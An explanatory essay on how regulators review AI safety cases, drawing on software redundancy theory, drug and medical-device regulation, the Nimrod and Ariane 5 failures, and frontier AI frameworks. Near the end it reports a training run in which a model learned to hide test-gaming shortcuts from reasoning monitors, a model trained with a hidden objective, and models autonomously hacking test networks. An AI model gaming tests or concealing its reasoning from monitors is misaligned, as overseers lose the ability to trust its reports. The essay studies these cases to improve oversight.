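If half of the misses have a common cause, three reviewers all miss the flaw about 16% of the time (0.15 + 0.0135). Even a hundred reviewers couldn't get the figure below 15%. A fourth reviewer would lower it by about one percentage point, whereas halving the share of misses with a common cause would lower it by about seven. Nobody knows this share, b, for AI safety cases, but even if it were only 0.1, three reviewers would all miss 5.4% of flaws, twice as many as independent reviewers would.

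### Hard flaws are hard for everyone

Reviewers can miss the same flaws even if they never talk to each other and have no common source of error. Software engineers discovered this when they had separate teams write versions of the same program to improve reliability. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, proved that such versions fail independently only if every input is equally difficult. Otherwise they tend to fail together on the hard inputs. The chance that two versions both fail is the variance in difficulty plus the square of the average failure rate.

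The same reasoning applies to reviewers and flaws. Suppose half of all flaws are easy, so that each reviewer misses them 10% of the time, and half are hard, so that each reviewer misses them 50% of the time. The average is still 30%. But two reviewers now both miss 13% of flaws (0.3² + 0.04) instead of 9%, and three miss 6.3% instead of 2.7%:

(0.1³ + 0.5³) / 2 = 0.063

All three reviewers would miss about 63 of 1,000 flaws, nearly all of them hard ones. The trick emails in the blackout case are probably a hard flaw, because to find it, a reviewer has to think of something that isn't in the file.

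In the 1980s, John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether different versions of a program fail independently, using 27 versions and a million test cases. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, report that the versions failed together far more often than independent ones would have. Groups of three versions that decided by majority vote were still about ten times as reliable on average as single versions, although people often cite the experiment as a reason not to bother with several versions. Some groups of three were less reliable than some single versions, so one excellent regulator might do better than three poor ones.

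### Reviewers with different methods

*Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* (Littlewood and Miller, 1989) extended the theory to teams that use different methods. Using different methods makes teams less likely to fail together. If the methods have opposite weaknesses, the teams can fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent.

Suppose one reviewer examines test records and misses 10% of measurement errors but 50% of reasoning errors. Another tries to invent attacks that the safety case doesn't cover, and misses 50% of measurement errors but 10% of reasoning errors. If the two kinds of error are equally common, each reviewer misses 30% overall. Together they miss only 5% of each kind (0.1 × 0.5), compared with 9% overall for two reviewers whose misses are independent (0.3 × 0.3) and 13% for two who use the same method.

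AI regulators therefore have a reason not to standardise their reviews completely. A shared manual would make their findings easier to compare, but it could lead them all to overlook the same errors. They could agree on a format for reporting their findings and still use different methods to look for flaws.

### Two lines of support for one claim

A developer can also use different methods within the safety case itself by supporting a claim with two separate arguments, which safety engineers call legs. Britain's Sizewell B nuclear plant used a two-legged argument for the software that shuts down its reactor. Bloomfield and Littlewood (2004), in *On the use of diverse arguments to increase confidence in dependability claims*, worked out how much a second leg might add.

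Suppose a developer's tests justify 90% confidence in a claim, provided that the tests resemble real use. The developer is 90% sure that they do. If it treats the claim as false whenever that assumption is false, its overall confidence is 81% (0.9 × 0.9). More tests of the same kind could not raise this above 90%, because the developer would still be only 90% sure that the tests resemble real use.

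A second set of tests, with its own assumption, helps if the two assumptions are unlikely to be false together:

| Support for the claim | Confidence |
|---|---|
| One set of tests | 81% |
| Two sets, whose assumptions are always true or false together | 81% |
| Two sets, with a 5% chance that both assumptions are false | 85.5% |
| Two sets, with a 1% chance that both assumptions are false | 89.1% |
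| One set of tests and a mathematical proof | 98.1% |

The proof helps so much because it leaves no statistical doubt if its assumptions are true. Bloomfield and Littlewood give those assumptions a 10% chance of being false. The tests alone leave a 19% doubt. If the two legs are independent, the claim can be wrong only when both fail, which has a probability of at most 1.9% (0.1 × 0.19).

The figures for two sets of tests are cautious because they assume that two sound sets give no more confidence than one. If two sound sets made the claim certain, and their assumptions were independent, confidence would be 97.2%. Because this range is so wide, the exact percentages matter less than the difference between repeating a kind of evidence and adding a new kind. Researchers are still working on how to quantify confidence in such arguments, and *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*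 (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) proposes a new method.

Developers can't yet prove that a language model will always refuse dangerous requests, but they can come close to proving some other claims about AI systems. If the chatbot in the blackout case has no network access, it can't attack a power grid itself, however skilled it is. That argument and the 200 failed attempts would be two legs for the same sub-claim. The first fails if somebody connects the chatbot to the internet, and the second fails if the testers gave up too early. Neither would help with the trick emails, because both support only the claim that the chatbot can't carry out the attack itself.

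Bloomfield and Littlewood doubt that separate lines of argument for the same claim are often independent. If engineers discover that their tests didn't resemble real use, they have reason to suspect that they misunderstood the system in other ways too. Physicists all over the world check each other's work, yet for more than a century even they overestimated how accurately they had measured constants such as the speed of light.

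### The case for one pooled review

So far, each extra review has also meant extra work. A fairer comparison gives the same resources to one shared review.

Suppose reviewers search at random, so that each month of searching has the same chance of finding a particular flaw. If one team misses 30% of flaws in two months, it would miss 2.7% in six months, the same as three independent teams that together search for two months each. The two arrangements also miss the same share when some flaws are harder to find than others (6.3% with the easy and hard flaws described earlier).

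A pooled team can do even better because it has to learn about the model only once. Suppose three teams each have three months and spend the first month learning how the model and its tests work, leaving six months of searching in total. A pooled team with the same nine months of work could spend one month learning and eight searching, which would cut its misses to 3.1%.

The table compares several review arrangements for finding 1,000 flaws, half of them measurement errors and half reasoning errors. In two months, one review method misses 10% of the measurement errors and 50% of the reasoning errors, while the other misses 50% of the measurement errors and 10% of the reasoning errors.

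| Arrangement | Flaws missed |
|---|---|
| One review | 300 |
| Three separate reviews, each searching half as long, all using one method | 193 |
| Three separate reviews, all using one method | 63 |
| One pooled review with all nine months, using one method | 31 |
| Three separate reviews, one of them using the other method | 15 |
| One pooled review with all nine months, divided between both methods | 2 or 3 |

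In this model, a pooled review works as well as separate reviews if regulators spend the same total amount on it. With the budget of one ordinary review, it would miss 300 flaws, and governments often share work because they want to spend less. A pooled review is also worse if its team uses only one method when separate teams would have used several.

The model's weak point is its assumption that every month offers a fresh chance to find a flaw. A team that has accepted a bad assumption may keep accepting it. In the blackout case, a reviewer could agree that an amateur must either hand over the attack or learn it, and then check test records for eight months without thinking of the emails. A new reviewer might think of them on the first day.

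New reviewers can help find flaws that others miss because of how they think, whereas more time helps with flaws that people miss because they are in a hurry. Regulators would therefore be sensible to pool the testing, which takes months, and read the argument separately, which might take each of them a week. The savings from pooled testing would easily pay for several extra readers.

### Leaving it to the others

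A regulator has less reason to review a case carefully if others are also reviewing it. If each reviewer independently misses 30% of flaws, the first finds 70 out of 100, the second finds another 21, and the third finds only about six more. The third regulator does as much work as the first for less than a tenth of the benefit.

The third regulator can reasonably do less if the others have done their part, but all three may reason this way at once. If each does a third of the searching it would have done alone, the three together find no more than one careful reviewer would. If each trusts the other two, nobody reviews the case, but the public still sees three approvals. Economists call this free-riding, which means benefiting from work that others do.

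A regulator can openly use another regulator's review and check what it leaves out, so reliance doesn't have to be free-riding. In *FDA first to global follow-on*, Kim, Urushihara and colleagues (2026) studied cancer drugs that the FDA had approved first through a fast route. In five of 18 cases, Australia's regulator matched the FDA on every point they compared, which is consistent with direct use of the FDA's review, a practice that official Australian policy allows. However, those five approvals took a median of 394 days, no faster than Australia's other approvals, so reliance doesn't automatically save time.

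AI regulators could measure the problem by planting known errors in a trial safety case and recording who found each one. Errors that every reviewer missed would show where their reviews share a weakness. If reviewers found fewer errors when they knew others were also looking, that would be evidence of free-riding.

### Thalidomide

Thalidomide, a sedative that doctors also gave to pregnant women for nausea, is the best-known case of a second review preventing a disaster. Richardson-Merrell applied to sell it in the United States in 1960. According to FDA's *Frances Oldham Kelsey*, the drug was already available in dozens of countries when Kelsey, a new reviewer at the agency, received the application.

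Frances Kelsey, who reviewed thalidomide for the FDA, refused to approve it because the evidence was inadequate. UChicago Medicine's *How a courageous physician-scientist saved the U.S. from a birth-defects catastrophe* describes an application that relied on anecdotes instead of clinical data. In February 1961, she saw a letter in a British medical journal about nerve damage in patients who had taken the drug. According to *US Regulatory Response to Thalidomide (1950-2000)*, she also asked for evidence that it was safe during pregnancy. In November 1961, doctors in Germany and Australia linked the drug to severe birth defects.

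More than 10,000 children worldwide were born with defects caused by thalidomide, but only 17 of the recognised cases were in the United States. Kelsey's review did not prevent those 17 cases. While the application was pending, the company distributed more than 2.5 million tablets to doctors, who gave them to about 20,000 patients in loosely controlled trials.

Canada also reviewed thalidomide, but its review didn't help. The government approved the drug in April 1961, and companies sold it until March 1962, three months after it had left the West German and British markets, according to The Canadian Encyclopedia's *Thalidomide in Canada*. The drug affected more than 100 Canadian children. According to *The Canadian Tragedy*, on the victims' association's site thalidomide.ca, Canada relied on the same information that American officials had found insufficient, and apparently didn't question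 the company's objectivity.

Kelsey noticed that the argument for safety was weak. She didn't discover the birth defects, which became visible in other countries while she waited for a better argument. She and the Canadian officials had much the same information, so they differed mainly in what they accepted as proof. An AI regulator could likewise reject a safety case without knowing how the model might cause a catastrophe. But with simultaneous releases, it would learn less by waiting.

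### How often American and European regulators disagree

The thalidomide case is famous because the second review worked, so it can't show how often second reviews matter. Comparisons of the FDA with the European Medicines Agency (EMA) give a better idea.

EMA and the FDA compared their decisions on 107 applications from 2014 to 2016 and found that they agreed more than 90% of the time. Brennan (2019) reports in *EMA and FDA Historically Agree on Just About Every New Drug Approval* that they disagreed about only two drugs after companies had resubmitted applications or asked for another review. According to EMA, decisions diverged most often because the agencies reached different conclusions about whether a drug worked. The next most common reason was differences in the data that companies submitted.

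Two regulators that each approved 95% of applications independently would still agree 90.5% of the time (0.95² + 0.05² = 0.905), so high agreement doesn't mean that the second review was useless or that the agencies think alike. Better evidence that they think alike is that they raised very similar scientific questions about the same applications. Most drugs that the FDA approved on a second attempt were approved with extra data that the EMA had already seen during its first review. The two agencies may therefore be good at spotting the same weaknesses, but they could also overlook some of the same problems.

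Counts of approvals exaggerate how often the FDA and EMA disagree, because companies don't always apply to both. Lau and Seifert (2025), in *Comparison of drug approvals of the FDA and EMA*, counted 347 new drugs that both agencies approved, 185 that only the FDA approved and 42 that only the EMA approved. Ding, Hopkins and Martin (2026), in *Discordance in orphan drug approvals*, examined 814 American approvals of treatments for rare diseases. The EU hadn't authorised 271 of them by the end of 2023, but the EMA had refused only nine of those. Ding and colleagues conclude that companies had never submitted most of the others.

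Disagreement seems to be more common when there is little evidence. *Approval of Cancer Drugs With Uncertain Therapeutic Value* covers 21 uses of cancer drugs that at least one of the agencies had approved on limited data. The EMA did not approve four of them and the FDA did not approve one, so the agencies disagreed on almost a quarter. The sample leaves out uses that both rejected. It is still probably a better guide to frontier AI than the 107 ordinary applications, because AI regulators also have little evidence and no settled acceptance criterion.

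A second regulator can also improve the evidence without changing the decision. Kim and colleagues found 24 cancer approvals in which the EMA relied on the same trials as the FDA. In 21 of them, the EMA used data from a different date, usually later, and it often considered a broader group of patients. An AI regulator that reviewed a model six months after another could similarly ask for records of real use that the first regulator couldn't have seen.

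Sometimes the agencies draw different conclusions from the same study, as they did about the Alzheimer's medicine aducanumab. Brennan describes a similar disagreement over a treatment for sickle cell disease. The FDA approved it because patients who took it in a trial made fewer hospital visits for painful crises than those on a placebo. The EMA's expert committee concluded that the main study didn't show that the drug reduced crises or hospital visits. The regulators could still have disagreed this way if they had shared the trial but reviewed the argument separately.

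### What repeated reviews cost

Repeated reviews can take a long time. In the study by Kim and colleagues, the EMA took a median of 419 days to approve the drugs, compared with 214 days for the FDA, although both figures include time waiting for companies to answer questions. If three reviews take two, three and four months, they take nine months one after another but four if done at the same time, as in Project Orbis. A delay can also reduce safety if the model would have helped defenders find and fix security flaws.

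Experts are also scarce. Bloomfield and Littlewood describe a safety-critical system on a Paris railway that had only about 20,000 lines of code but needed 100 person-years of safety work. Three countries that each repeated all of it would need 300 person-years. If each reviewer independently misses 30% of flaws, a third review of one model finds about six more flaws out of 100, while a first review of another model finds 70 out of 100. A country with one good team should therefore usually send it to a model that nobody has examined.

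More reviewers also means more people who could leak a secret. If each of n organisations has a chance s of leaking a file, the chance of at least one leak is

1 − (1 − s)ⁿ

If each organisation has a 2% chance of leaking a file, sharing it with five regulators instead of one raises the risk of a leak from 2% to almost 10%. A leaked safety case could contain instructions for getting past a model's safeguards. Regulators could reduce that risk by agreeing that all five get the full argument but only one or two see the details of successful attacks.

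## How templates and copied arguments hide hazards

Reviewers have the most trouble noticing a hazard that is missing from the file, and reuse can spread the same omission to many files. Suppose a government turned the blackout case into a template. Every company that filled it in would test whether its chatbot could carry out the attack and whether it could teach an amateur to, but the template would have no blank for the trick emails. After 20 approvals, those two questions would look like a complete list.

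Copying a safety argument can bring back a hazard that the original handled properly. An assumption may stop being true, or small changes may add up over several versions. People may also fill in a template without thinking much about the system. Other industries have well-documented cases of all these problems.

### The Nimrod

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Leaking fuel had touched a very hot air pipe in the lower fuselage. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, and the Ministry of Defence had finished a safety case for the Nimrod fleet the year before.

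The lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave reported the findings of his official inquiry in *The Nimrod Review* (2009). According to its executive summary, reprinted in *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, BAE Systems left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified". Hazard H73, the danger of a fire around the hot pipe, was both "Open" and "Unclassified". The Ministry's own team later rated it "Tolerable". QinetiQ, the independent adviser, signed off BAE's work without reading any of BAE's reports.

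All three organisations assumed that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for 30 years, and they treated the safety case as paperwork to record what they already believed. Britain's military air regulator, the Military Aviation Authority, lists the resulting errors in its *Manual of Air System Safety Cases*. The case credited the compartment with fire detection and suppression systems, but the compartment had neither. It also described the hot pipe as used only to start the engines, when crews used it throughout the flight. It gave the expected rate of leaks from a fuel coupling as one per million flying hours, but by 2006 the operational aircraft had a leak about every fortnight.

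The false claim about fire suppression was worse than a gap, because it gave readers a reason to stop worrying about fire.

The case also missed the most likely source of the fuel, a valve just in front of the compartment. During air-to-air refuelling, fuel could spill from the valve, run back along the outside of the aircraft and seep in through the joints. Earlier flights had shown that this could happen. Someone who looked only inside the compartment could easily miss the hazard, much as someone who looks only at the blackout case's two branches could miss the emails.

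Military safety cases in general had similar problems. In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, Haddon-Cave (2017) complained that they tended to follow the same mechanical format and that secretaries at consulting firms had prepared some of them. The Military Aviation Authority warns that reuse can make safety cases routine, and that organisations should worry when every case in a field starts to look the same.

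### Ariane 5

The first Ariane 5 rocket broke up about 40 seconds into its flight sequence on 4 June 1996. *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (Lions, 1996), the official inquiry's report, states that the rocket's navigation units ran almost the same software as those on Ariane 4.

One step in that software converted a number related to horizontal speed into a format that could hold values only up to 32,767. Engineers had identified seven numbers that might not fit when converted. They protected only four, partly to keep the computer below 80% of its capacity, and reasoned that the other three were physically limited or had a large safety margin. That worked on Ariane 4, but Ariane 5 picked up horizontal speed much faster. The number didn't fit, and the unit shut itself down as its designers had specified. The backup unit, which ran the same software, had just failed for the same reason.

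Ariane 5 didn't need the calculation after lift-off. On earlier rockets, engineers had kept it running so that they could restart a countdown quickly after a late hold, which they had done once, in 1989. They kept it on Ariane 5 because it seemed unwise to change software that worked.

The companies involved had agreed to leave Ariane 5's flight path out of the navigation unit's specification, so nobody tested the unit against that flight path. The inquiry concluded that a ground test with simulated flight data would have revealed the fault. Outside reviewers had little chance of spotting the assumption, because the code didn't explain it and the project had so much other documentation.

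The safety argument for Ariane 5's navigation software became wrong even though the software hadn't changed, because the rocket around it was new. A review that examined only changed parts would have skipped the navigation unit. The Lions report recommended that every critical device come with a declaration of its limits. From this declaration, as from the assumptions in a modular safety case, the next engineer would learn what to check.

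### Medical devices

Most medical devices reach the American market through a process called 510(k), in which the manufacturer shows the FDA that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale, known as the predicate. The predicate may itself have qualified by resembling a still older device.

Small differences can add up along such a chain. *Left to Their Own Devices* gives an example that began in 1995, when the FDA cleared a system that screened people for illegal drugs. In 2005 the agency cleared software that helps diagnose autoimmune disorders, on the grounds that it was equivalent to the drug screen. In 2008 it cleared a test that helps identify where a cancer started, this time based on equivalence to the autoimmune software. According to the paper, all three use a computer to compare samples with a database, but their mistakes would harm patients in very different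 ways.

Researchers call this "predicate creep". *Identification of predicate creep under the 510(k) process* lists metal-on-metal hip implants among the well-known failures that predicate creep contributed to. *The regulatory ancestral network of surgical meshes* traces 11 meshes that each had more than 100 descendants, and reports finding no clinical data for any of them in the FDA's public summaries.

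The recall data are worrying but less clear. *Use of Recalled Devices in New Device Authorizations* (2023) covers devices with Class I recalls, the FDA's most serious kind, from 2017 to 2021. Of the 127 with identifiable predicates, 56 (44%) had a predicate with a Class I recall of its own. Devices based on such predicates were 6.4 times as likely to have a later Class I recall as matched devices. Some of this difference may be because certain kinds of device are inherently risky, whichever predicates they use.

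A study published on the same day found much less overlap. RAPS (2023), a society for regulatory professionals, reports that about 11% of 35,176 devices cleared between 2003 and 2018 had a Class I or moderate-risk recall. Only 6.1% of those recalled devices cited a predicate that had also been recalled. The 6.1% and 44% aren't directly comparable because this study included less serious recalls, but the 44% is probably not typical of recalled devices.

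Copying an older design may even help, because a long record of use can reveal faults before anyone copies them. According to the abstract of *Association Between Regulatory Submission Characteristics and Recalls of Medical Devices*, devices with older predicates had slightly fewer recalls.

A fuller review doesn't guarantee safety either. Craven (2026) reports in *Study highlights limits of premarket evaluation for identifying recalls* that more than a third of high-risk therapeutic devices approved over the last decade had serious recalls. These devices are riskier to begin with, so the figure doesn't show that the 510(k) process is safer.

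AI regulators could at least track which safety cases were based on earlier ones. If each safety case named the earlier case it was based on, a regulator that discovered a flaw in one could quickly find all the cases derived from it, directly or indirectly.

### Risks the companies share and omit

Frontier developers' safety frameworks already look fairly similar. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), from the evaluation organisation METR, compares the frameworks of 12 companies as they stood in December 2025. All 12 promise safeguards on released models, some form of accountability and regular updates. The risks they listed by name varied more:

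| Risk | Frameworks that listed it |
|---|---|
| Chemical or biological weapons | 11 |
| Cyberattacks or malware | 11 |
| AI that speeds up AI research | 6 |
| Loss of control or misalignment | 3 |
| Manipulation or persuasion | 2 |

Some of this agreement is healthy, since experts in different companies may independently conclude that bioweapons deserve attention. But a new company that modeled its framework on most existing ones would probably leave out manipulation, which the European Code requires every signatory to assess.

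The METR comparison records what each framework contains but doesn't assess its quality. Researchers at SaferAI, a French nonprofit, scored 12 companies' frameworks against 65 criteria in December 2025, and the scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would score only 52%. Companies generally had no numerical limit on acceptable risk and no systematic way to look for unknown risks. The second gap matters most here, because a company can't find new hazards by copying frameworks that include no method for finding them.

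### "Similarly safe or safer"

The European Code also allows a form of clearance by similarity. For a particular risk, a developer can treat a new model as "similarly safe or safer" compared with an earlier one, called a safe reference model, and skip the independent external evaluation that the Code normally requires.

The conditions are fairly strict. The earlier model must have gone through the Code's full risk assessment, with a report to the AI Office, or have been on the market before the Code was published in July 2025. The developer must know the earlier model well, have no good reason to think its risks are unacceptable, and foresee no materially different way for the new model to cause harm. The new model must score no higher on relevant benchmarks, apart from minor increases that don't materially raise the risk, and have no known differences in design, behaviour or safeguards that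 could foreseeably make it more dangerous.

A new flagship model usually improves too much on its predecessor to qualify, so the rule should mainly help with smaller or cheaper versions.

The Code is stricter about references than the FDA, which lets manufacturers use a recalled device as a predicate. Under the Code, a model loses its reference status if its risks no longer look acceptable, and a developer that relied on it has six months to find another reference or do the work it skipped.

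The allowance for minor increases could still lead to something like predicate creep. Suppose each new version scores one percentage point higher on a hacking benchmark, and each becomes the reference for the next. The twelfth new version would score 12 points above the original, although no single increase looked important. It isn't clear whether a model that took the lighter route can serve as a reference. The AI Office could remove the doubt by requiring developers to compare every new version with the last one that outside evaluators tested.

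### The argument from inability

AISI's 2024 template for "inability" arguments shows how quickly an assumption can become outdated. Under the template, a developer lists the ways a model could help with a cyberattack, chooses test tasks to represent each one, and shows that the model fails at them. This argument was reasonable for many models at the time.

By April 2026, the AI Security Institute (AISI) had reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete AISI's simulated 32-step attack on a small company network, succeeding in three of ten attempts. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, which AISI published on 1 December 2026, covers its hardest test network, which has stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. The two OpenAI models took over Zero Energy in every completed run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did.

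Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra hacked a simulated network in all 12 runs. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing. However, no security team was watching the network, a setup error gave the model a head start, and the model's cyber safeguards were off. The public therefore may not be able to do the same to a real company.

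However, adding the missing safeguards wouldn't fix an argument from inability, because that argument is about what the model could do without them. The developer of such a model would have to argue that its safeguards work, which requires different evidence, and recheck the safeguards it already had. Staff who review suspicious conversations within a day may stop an amateur who needs a week of help, but not an agent that finishes in five hours.

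Developers could put an expiry date on such arguments, but the date is hard to choose. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports AISI's November 2025 estimate that the length of cyber tasks models can reliably complete was doubling every eight months. Three months later, AISI revised that to 4.7 months. Suppose today's best model can complete tasks a quarter as long as a dangerous attack. The two doublings needed to close the gap would take 16 months at the older rate and about nine at the newer one, so an expiry date based on the older estimate would be more than six months late. Later models have outpaced even the newer projection.

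### A mistake in one training run

Some hazards come from an accident in training a single model, so no earlier safety case could have mentioned them. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes one at Google. Developers often read a model's written reasoning to check for improper shortcuts, such as changing a test so that faulty code passes. In one training run, Google accidentally applied a penalty for such shortcuts to the reasoning itself.

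After the penalty, the model openly discussed 61% fewer shortcuts, but the share it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. The penalty had taught it not to mention shortcuts, so the drop didn't show that it was taking fewer.

A developer filling in a standard template could easily have recorded this as good news. If the template had a field for how often monitors saw shortcuts in the model's reasoning, the correct entry would have been "61% less often than before". A comparison with an earlier model could have been just as reassuring. The flaw was in the training process and its effect on the evidence, so someone had to check what the model did as well as what it wrote.

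Now that Google has published the mistake, a template could include a question about whether any penalty affected the model's reasoning. But the next accident will probably be different, so it might be more useful to ask the people who ran the particular training run what went wrong or differed from plan.

### Leveson's objection

In a 2011 paper, *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation*, the MIT engineer Nancy Leveson argues that the purpose of a safety case invites confirmation bias. An engineer trying to prove that a system is safe will tend to look for evidence of safety, and to interpret doubtful evidence more favourably than an engineer trying to show that the system is dangerous.

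Templates probably make this bias worse, because the conclusion is already on the page when the author starts. The top box reads "this model is acceptably safe", and the author then fills in the boxes beneath it. Haddon-Cave, who has seen Goal Structuring Notation diagrams that were yards long, similarly warns that their complexity can offer false comfort.

Haddon-Cave nevertheless called safety cases "invaluable" and recommended that the military keep them. He wanted to rename them "Risk Cases", make them shorter, and give the people who fly and maintain the aircraft a major role in writing them. He also agreed with two safety engineers at York, John McDermid and Tim Kelly, that the argument in a case should be that "the risks are controlled" rather than that "the system is safe", and that the case should show where more work is needed.

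Renaming the safety case won't change a company's interest in releasing its product, though. Neither will Leveson's preferred alternative, in which engineers search for hazards from the start of a design. If the company's own staff do the searching and the company decides when they have finished, they face much the same temptation to overlook hazards. Her objection is a good reason to change who looks for problems and what happens when they find one.

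### Remedies, and whether they work

One remedy is to write doubts into the case. Safety engineers use the term "defeater" for a reason why a claim might be false, and Bloomfield and Rushby's Assurance 2.0 method requires authors to look for defeaters and address them. In the blackout case, "the chatbot might help in some third way" would be a defeater. Google does something similar in its safety report on Gemini 4 Argon, which has about three pages on the key assumptions behind its loss-of-control assessment. The cybersecurity chapter has no "key assumptions" section.

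Recording a doubt is not enough to stop a system from being used. In the Nimrod safety case, BAE Systems recorded 40% of the hazards as open, and the aircraft kept flying. A doubt about a catastrophic hazard has to block approval until someone resolves it.

A company can also pay a reviewer to refute the case. OpenAI's guidelines require something similar, a dissenting report from another team member. The psychologist Charlan Nemeth and colleagues found in 2001 that people came up with more original ideas when they faced somebody who really disagreed than when somebody played devil's advocate. Hiring a critic who already doubts the argument may therefore work better than assigning the role to a colleague.

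Critics also need enough access. In a 2025 experiment, Anthropic trained a model to have a hidden objective and asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. Three succeeded. The team that failed could talk to the model but, unlike the others, couldn't inspect its internals or training data. This is some of the best evidence that paid critics can find a hidden flaw in a language model, although it covers only one model, and the teams knew there was something to find. Paying an independent adviser also achieves nothing if the adviser doesn't read the file, as happened with QinetiQ in the Nimrod case.

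The most direct way to find hazards that a template has no blank for is to search for them afresh, before anyone opens the old safety case. The search needs people who know how the system works in practice. Very few people at the Nimrod's home base knew that its safety case existed, although the crews could have said when they used the hot pipe. For a frontier model, the search should include the engineers who ran the training and people who defend real networks. There is little direct evidence from AI on how many extra hazards this would find.

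Other industries have long used expiry dates. British offshore operators must thoroughly review their safety cases at least every five years, which would be far too slow for AI. In many cases, a condition would work better than a date. For example, an argument from inability could expire as soon as any model from the same developer completed half of a test attack. Ariane's engineers also needed a condition, because their assumption about horizontal speed would have held indefinitely on Ariane 4.

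Regulators can save a lot of work by focusing on what has changed since the last approval. But they have to include changes in the system's surroundings, as Ariane 5 shows, and examine how changes combine, which reviewers of the 737 MAX failed to do. A sensible compromise would be to focus on changes most of the time and periodically review the whole argument from the beginning.

The Nimrod reforms suggest that good advice isn't enough. After Haddon-Cave's 2009 report, the Military Aviation Authority set out to fix the problems he had described, but its audits still found that people had a poor understanding of how to develop a robust safety case. Too often, a case was a store of evidence with no argument connecting it to the claim.

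### What templates catch

Templates also prevent omissions, and this benefit can be large. Eight hospitals around the world introduced a short checklist for surgical teams, with items such as confirming the patient's identity, and a 2009 study found that deaths fell from 1.5% to 0.8% of patients. The study compared death rates before and after the change, so other improvements may have contributed.

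The checklist had less impressive results when a government required it everywhere. A 2014 study of 101 hospitals in Ontario found no significant fall in deaths after they adopted it. One plausible explanation is that some teams ticked the boxes without having the conversations the boxes were supposed to prompt, which is also what went wrong with the Nimrod.

A good template would be especially useful to AI companies with small safety teams. It would also make omissions easier for regulators to notice, because a missing hazard would leave an empty heading. Only two of the 12 frameworks in the METR comparison listed manipulation, and a regulator reading a free-form argument would have to notice such an omission unaided.

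Some failures in other industries are even reasons to ask more standard questions. If Ariane's navigation unit had come with a compulsory statement of its limits, an engineer could have compared those limits with the new rocket's flight path. The Nimrod's hazard list already recorded each hazard's status and correctly showed H73 as open. A clerk with no knowledge of aircraft could have stopped the approval by applying a rule that no catastrophic hazard may remain open.

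AI regulators could therefore require fixed headings for known hazards and refuse any case that leaves a heading unanswered. They could also require the developer to write a few pages from scratch for each model, covering what is new about it, what happened during its training, and how someone might try to prove the case wrong.
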